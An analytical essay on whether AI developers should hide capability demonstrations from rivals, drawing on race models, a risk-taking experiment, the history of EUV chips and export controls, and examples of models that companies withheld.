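Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that if AI developers shared their code and ideas freely, more of them would reach the frontier at about the same time, and the leader could no longer pause without losing its place. For example, if a developer needed six months to add safety controls to a finished system, a less careful rival would overtake it in a close race. The leader would also find it hard to use controls that made its system slower or less capable.

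By this argument, withholding is useful if the leader gains time and spends it on safety. A developer that paused for six months today would probably lose its lead, because the best open-weight models usually trail the frontier by three to eight months, and the leading American companies are often closer to one another than that.

Bostrom worries mainly about sharing code and scientific ideas, and says only that openness about capabilities might have the same effect. He favors openness about safety methods and goals.

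### How knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, studied this problem with a simple model:

- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so cutting safety helps a team win.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
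- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e*, also between 0 and 1, measures enmity.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team must set its safety just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. It would then expect to get about *s* − Δ. If it let the leader win, it would expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It stops competing when the two are equal:

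s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e

A closer race is more dangerous. For example, with full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with one in which teams know only their own capability and one in which they don't know even that. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

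| Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (μ) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. If teams know their own capabilities, whether it is safer for them to know their rivals' too depends on the circumstances. In the third row, where enmity is moderate and capability matters less, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

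A demonstration might also change what teams know about their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues point out that AI developers may be ignorant of it, because nobody knows how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. Showing that one approach works could take teams out of that ignorance, which is the safest condition in the model. But every team in the model is already racing, so the model can't show whether proof would bring in new competitors or help existing ones finish sooner.

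Later work makes the case for secrecy weaker. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 99% chance when *m* is 10. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety sharply if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information.

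They expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search through many ideas and high when a new technology is a version of an existing one. By that reasoning, publicity would be more dangerous in a race to build a larger version of a familiar model than in a search for a new method.

Secrecy can also start a race against a rival that is barely competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as saying he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

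Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when a rival does. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people in a game. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe move also paid more immediately, but it increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. In the fullest analysis, seeing the other player choose the unsafe move raised a player's odds of choosing it in the next round by about 80%, other things being equal. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks.

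This evidence is only suggestive. The experiment supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance, and they found these patterns afterwards. The effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in the other. People playing for small sums may also behave differently from companies or governments.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly argues that a country that races to build artificial general intelligence makes its opponents more likely to race too. If this is right, a country that hides its results but visibly races will still alarm its rivals.

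### Why an AI demonstration usually reveals less than Hiroshima did

Hiroshima settled the yes-or-no question of whether an atomic bomb would work. Evidence of AI progress comes in many smaller results, such as a higher test score or a longer task completed. Rivals learn a little more from each result about what is possible, and they can often predict it from published trends. A company that hides one result usually removes only a small part of the evidence that rivals have.

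One exception is OpenAI's o1, whose scores showed that a model could improve a great deal by reasoning for longer. Hiding a result like that could slow rivals more, because seeing it helps them decide where to put their effort.

The bomb also gave no help to anyone who wanted to copy it, except through fallout and wreckage, so Stalin had to rely on spies for that. Releasing an AI product gives rivals proof that it works and some help in building their own, because they can train models on its outputs (distillation). If a company announces results without releasing the product, rivals get mostly the proof.

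Stalin was also a late entrant who had not yet paid for a full program. Several AI companies, by contrast, are already spending heavily because they expect better models to be possible and valuable. They already meet the condition pV > C, so another demonstration may change which method they try but probably not whether they compete.

These differences limit what a leader can gain by waiting. Suppose a rival would reach a capability in month *U* without seeing a demonstration, or *L* months after seeing one in month *D*. Then it finishes in month

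min(U, D + L)

In this example, *U* is 15 and *L* is 8.

| What happens | First demonstration | Rival finishes |
|---|---|---|
| The leader shows its result at once | Month 3 | Month 11 |
| The leader waits, but another company shows the same result | Month 5 | Month 13 |
| The leader waits six months and nobody else shows it | Month 9 | Month 15 |

If the leader stays silent for six months, it delays the rival by only four months, because the rival would have finished in month 15 anyway. If another company demonstrates the capability two months after the leader could have, the leader's silence delays the rival by only two months. Withholding works best when the result is surprising, rivals are not already close to it, and no other company is likely to reveal it.

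### Chips and the machines that make them

AI developers need advanced chips much as Kurchatov needed uranium, and the United States has tried to restrict China's supply much as Groves tried to restrict the Soviet Union's. But uranium was in the ground in many countries, while the most advanced chips depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and ASML has never sold one to China. The machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print tiny circuits on silicon. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, each costs about $250 million and weighs about 180 tons, and ASML took nearly two decades to perfect them before commercial use began in 2019.

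Everyone has known since at least 2019 that EUV machines work, yet China is still trying to copy them. Daily Sabah's *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025), a Reuters investigation, reported that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. The engineers worked under false names and used parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). Jacobs writes in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that the prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The official target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

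Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports on a separate project by a start-up in Shanghai, whose light source produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial machines use hundreds of watts. China was still far behind ASML despite its claims of progress in October 2026, according to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

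If China makes its first working EUV chips in 2030, it will have done so eleven years after the technology entered commercial use, even with help from former insiders, salvaged parts and strong government support. Groves would have recognized the difficulty. The mirrors alone take months to make and align, and the Chinese institute developing its own still trails the German firm Zeiss in accuracy and consistency.

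China has also found it hard to copy machines that it can examine. It has more than 300 ASML systems, including older ones that use deep ultraviolet light, or DUV. Yet it began mass-producing its own advanced DUV machines only in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The state-owned manufacturer planned to make about five that year and 20 the next, and a source told Reuters that the machines were still far from matching ASML's. Part of the delay may be because Chinese chipmakers could buy from ASML and so had less reason to build their own.

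Export controls have changed that incentive. Washington began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales in 2018. The Shenzhen prototype belongs to a six-year national program that Reuters described in December 2025, so the program seems to have begun soon after the restrictions. In *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), ASML's finance chief says even tighter controls would speed up Chinese development. ASML has an interest in saying so, because it expected about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China. But he may well be right, since controls make a domestic machine more valuable to China.

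That doesn't mean the controls have failed. China could be working harder because of them and still be years behind where it would be if it could buy the machines. A supplier can also keep some control after a sale, but nobody can withdraw a demonstration. The output of Chinese factories would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article on an American bill that would extend the restrictions to servicing. The Dutch government rejected the bill, but finanzen.at's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports that at the end of November American lawmakers were negotiating to include it in the annual defense law.

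For an AI rival that already believes in a method, as EleutherAI did, a shortage of chips is probably a bigger obstacle than the lack of another demonstration. Withholding a result would matter more for a company like Google before GPT-3, when it had plenty of chips but was apparently unsure how to use them.

### Government programs since 2025

No government has openly responded to an AI demonstration with a crash program, as Stalin did after Hiroshima. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, but he left most of the response to private companies.

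The Genesis Mission is the American program that sounds most like a crash program. In the executive order that launched it in November 2025, Trump compared its urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project, but the resemblance is mostly in the language. He told the Department of Energy to bring government supercomputers and scientific data together in a platform for training AI models and automating research. The mission is meant to speed up science in many fields, rather than to match a particular capability that a rival has shown. And an executive order cannot give a program money that Congress has not provided.

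China's "AI Plus" program, which the State Council announced in August 2025, sets targets for spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Like the plan that followed AlphaGo's victories, it covers far more than any one demonstration had shown to be possible.

The Chinese chip program is much closer to Stalin's. According to Jacobs, a Communist Party commission oversees it under Ding Xuexiang, an ally of President Xi Jinping, and Huawei coordinates the companies and state institutes involved. It has a specific goal, to make advanced chips without foreign technology. But it seems to be a response to losing access to machines that everyone knew worked. The American controls made success more valuable but did not change the evidence that it was possible.

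No government has announced a response like Stalin's, but one could be running an AI crash program in secret. Groves had not heard of Stalin's program in November 1945. Large programs are harder to hide now because new data centers are visible in satellite images, but a government could take over existing ones instead of building its own.

### Three capabilities that companies held back

Anthropic made the clearest attempt to avoid a demonstration. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic later explained that it wanted to be careful about demonstrating advanced capabilities, even if it didn't publish how it had achieved them. It released Claude in March 2023, when public models were closer to Claude's level.

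OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had an unreleased chatbot of its own, but it reportedly treated ChatGPT as an emergency and hurried to release a competitor. This is good evidence that a public demonstration can make a rival act on something it already knows how to do. ChatGPT threatened Google's business and proved that the public wanted chatbots, which Google already knew were possible.

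Anthropic's restraint may have delayed that rush by a few months. The delay could hardly have exceeded about half a year, roughly the time between Claude's training and ChatGPT's release. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumors of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI shortly before its managers decided to launch ChatGPT within weeks. If the rumors influenced that decision, Claude helped bring about the demonstration that Anthropic had tried to avoid by not releasing it.

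In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software, but did not release it to everyone. The public still learned how good the model was at hacking, so rivals had proof that an AI could do this even though they could not use the model.

Restricting the model could not have slowed OpenAI much, because GPT-5.5 must have been nearly finished by then. It might have slowed companies that rely on distillation, which could be one reason Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still weak at hacking in July. It is clearer that the restriction gave defenders time to prepare than that it delayed rivals.

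In October 2026, OpenAI went further in demonstrating a capability without sharing it, publishing 722 mathematical papers by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematicians could study the results, but rivals could not question the model or collect examples of how it reached them.

This is a closer parallel to Hiroshima than most AI demonstrations, because it showed a result without offering the product. It still gave rivals more than the explosion gave Stalin, since they could use the proofs as training material or test problems. A mathematician can also learn from a proof why a theorem is true, while the ruins of a city contain almost no information about how to enrich uranium.

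Rivals rarely explain in public why they changed their plans, so outsiders can't easily judge how they reacted to the papers. Useful evidence would be a decision made just after publication, such as a rival moving chips or researchers to mathematics. A similar model from a rival in 2027 would not show that the papers influenced it, because several companies had already been working on mathematics for years.

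### What secrecy costs outsiders

A company that hides a capability from rivals may also hide it from regulators, who cannot prepare for a danger they don't know about. Meanwhile, the company can keep using the model to develop its next one, so the public may become less and less aware of what AI can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy and make it harder to debate the risks in public. If voters and officials underestimate those risks, they have less reason to slow the race.

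Confidential testing can solve part of the problem. A company can let a government institute examine a model before the public sees it, as the British and American institutes have done. But publishing the findings also demonstrates the capability, as the British report on Mythos Preview did. Keeping them confidential would avoid this, but then citizens and independent experts would have to trust the company and the officials.

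Defenders have the strongest claim to early access when a model can find flaws in software. If open-weight models continue to trail by several months in hacking, organizations with early access will have those months to fix their systems before attackers can download a comparable model. Organizations without early access get less protection, and they may be the ones least able to afford their own security experts.

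Withholding a model also prevents safety researchers outside the company from studying its answers, which they could do if it were sold as a paid service. Bostrom's openness paper recommends partial openness, which would let outsiders help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. A company could let in a small group this way without publishing its code. A larger group is more likely to leak the secret, but a company that expects rivals to catch up within months has little to lose by letting in more safety researchers.

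Secrecy can also prevent agreements that would make a race less dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues concede that keeping knowledge private can make it harder for teams to trust each other. A leader might do better to trade some of what it knows. In the model in *The IAEA Solution*, the weaker side agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries. The two sides can sometimes keep such a pact without outside enforcement, because each has something to lose by breaking it. The leader could keep the dangerous method secret and share, for example, medical or scientific uses of AI. But the weaker side would have to believe the offer was worth more than catching up, and the leader might have to demonstrate some of its capabilities to persuade it.
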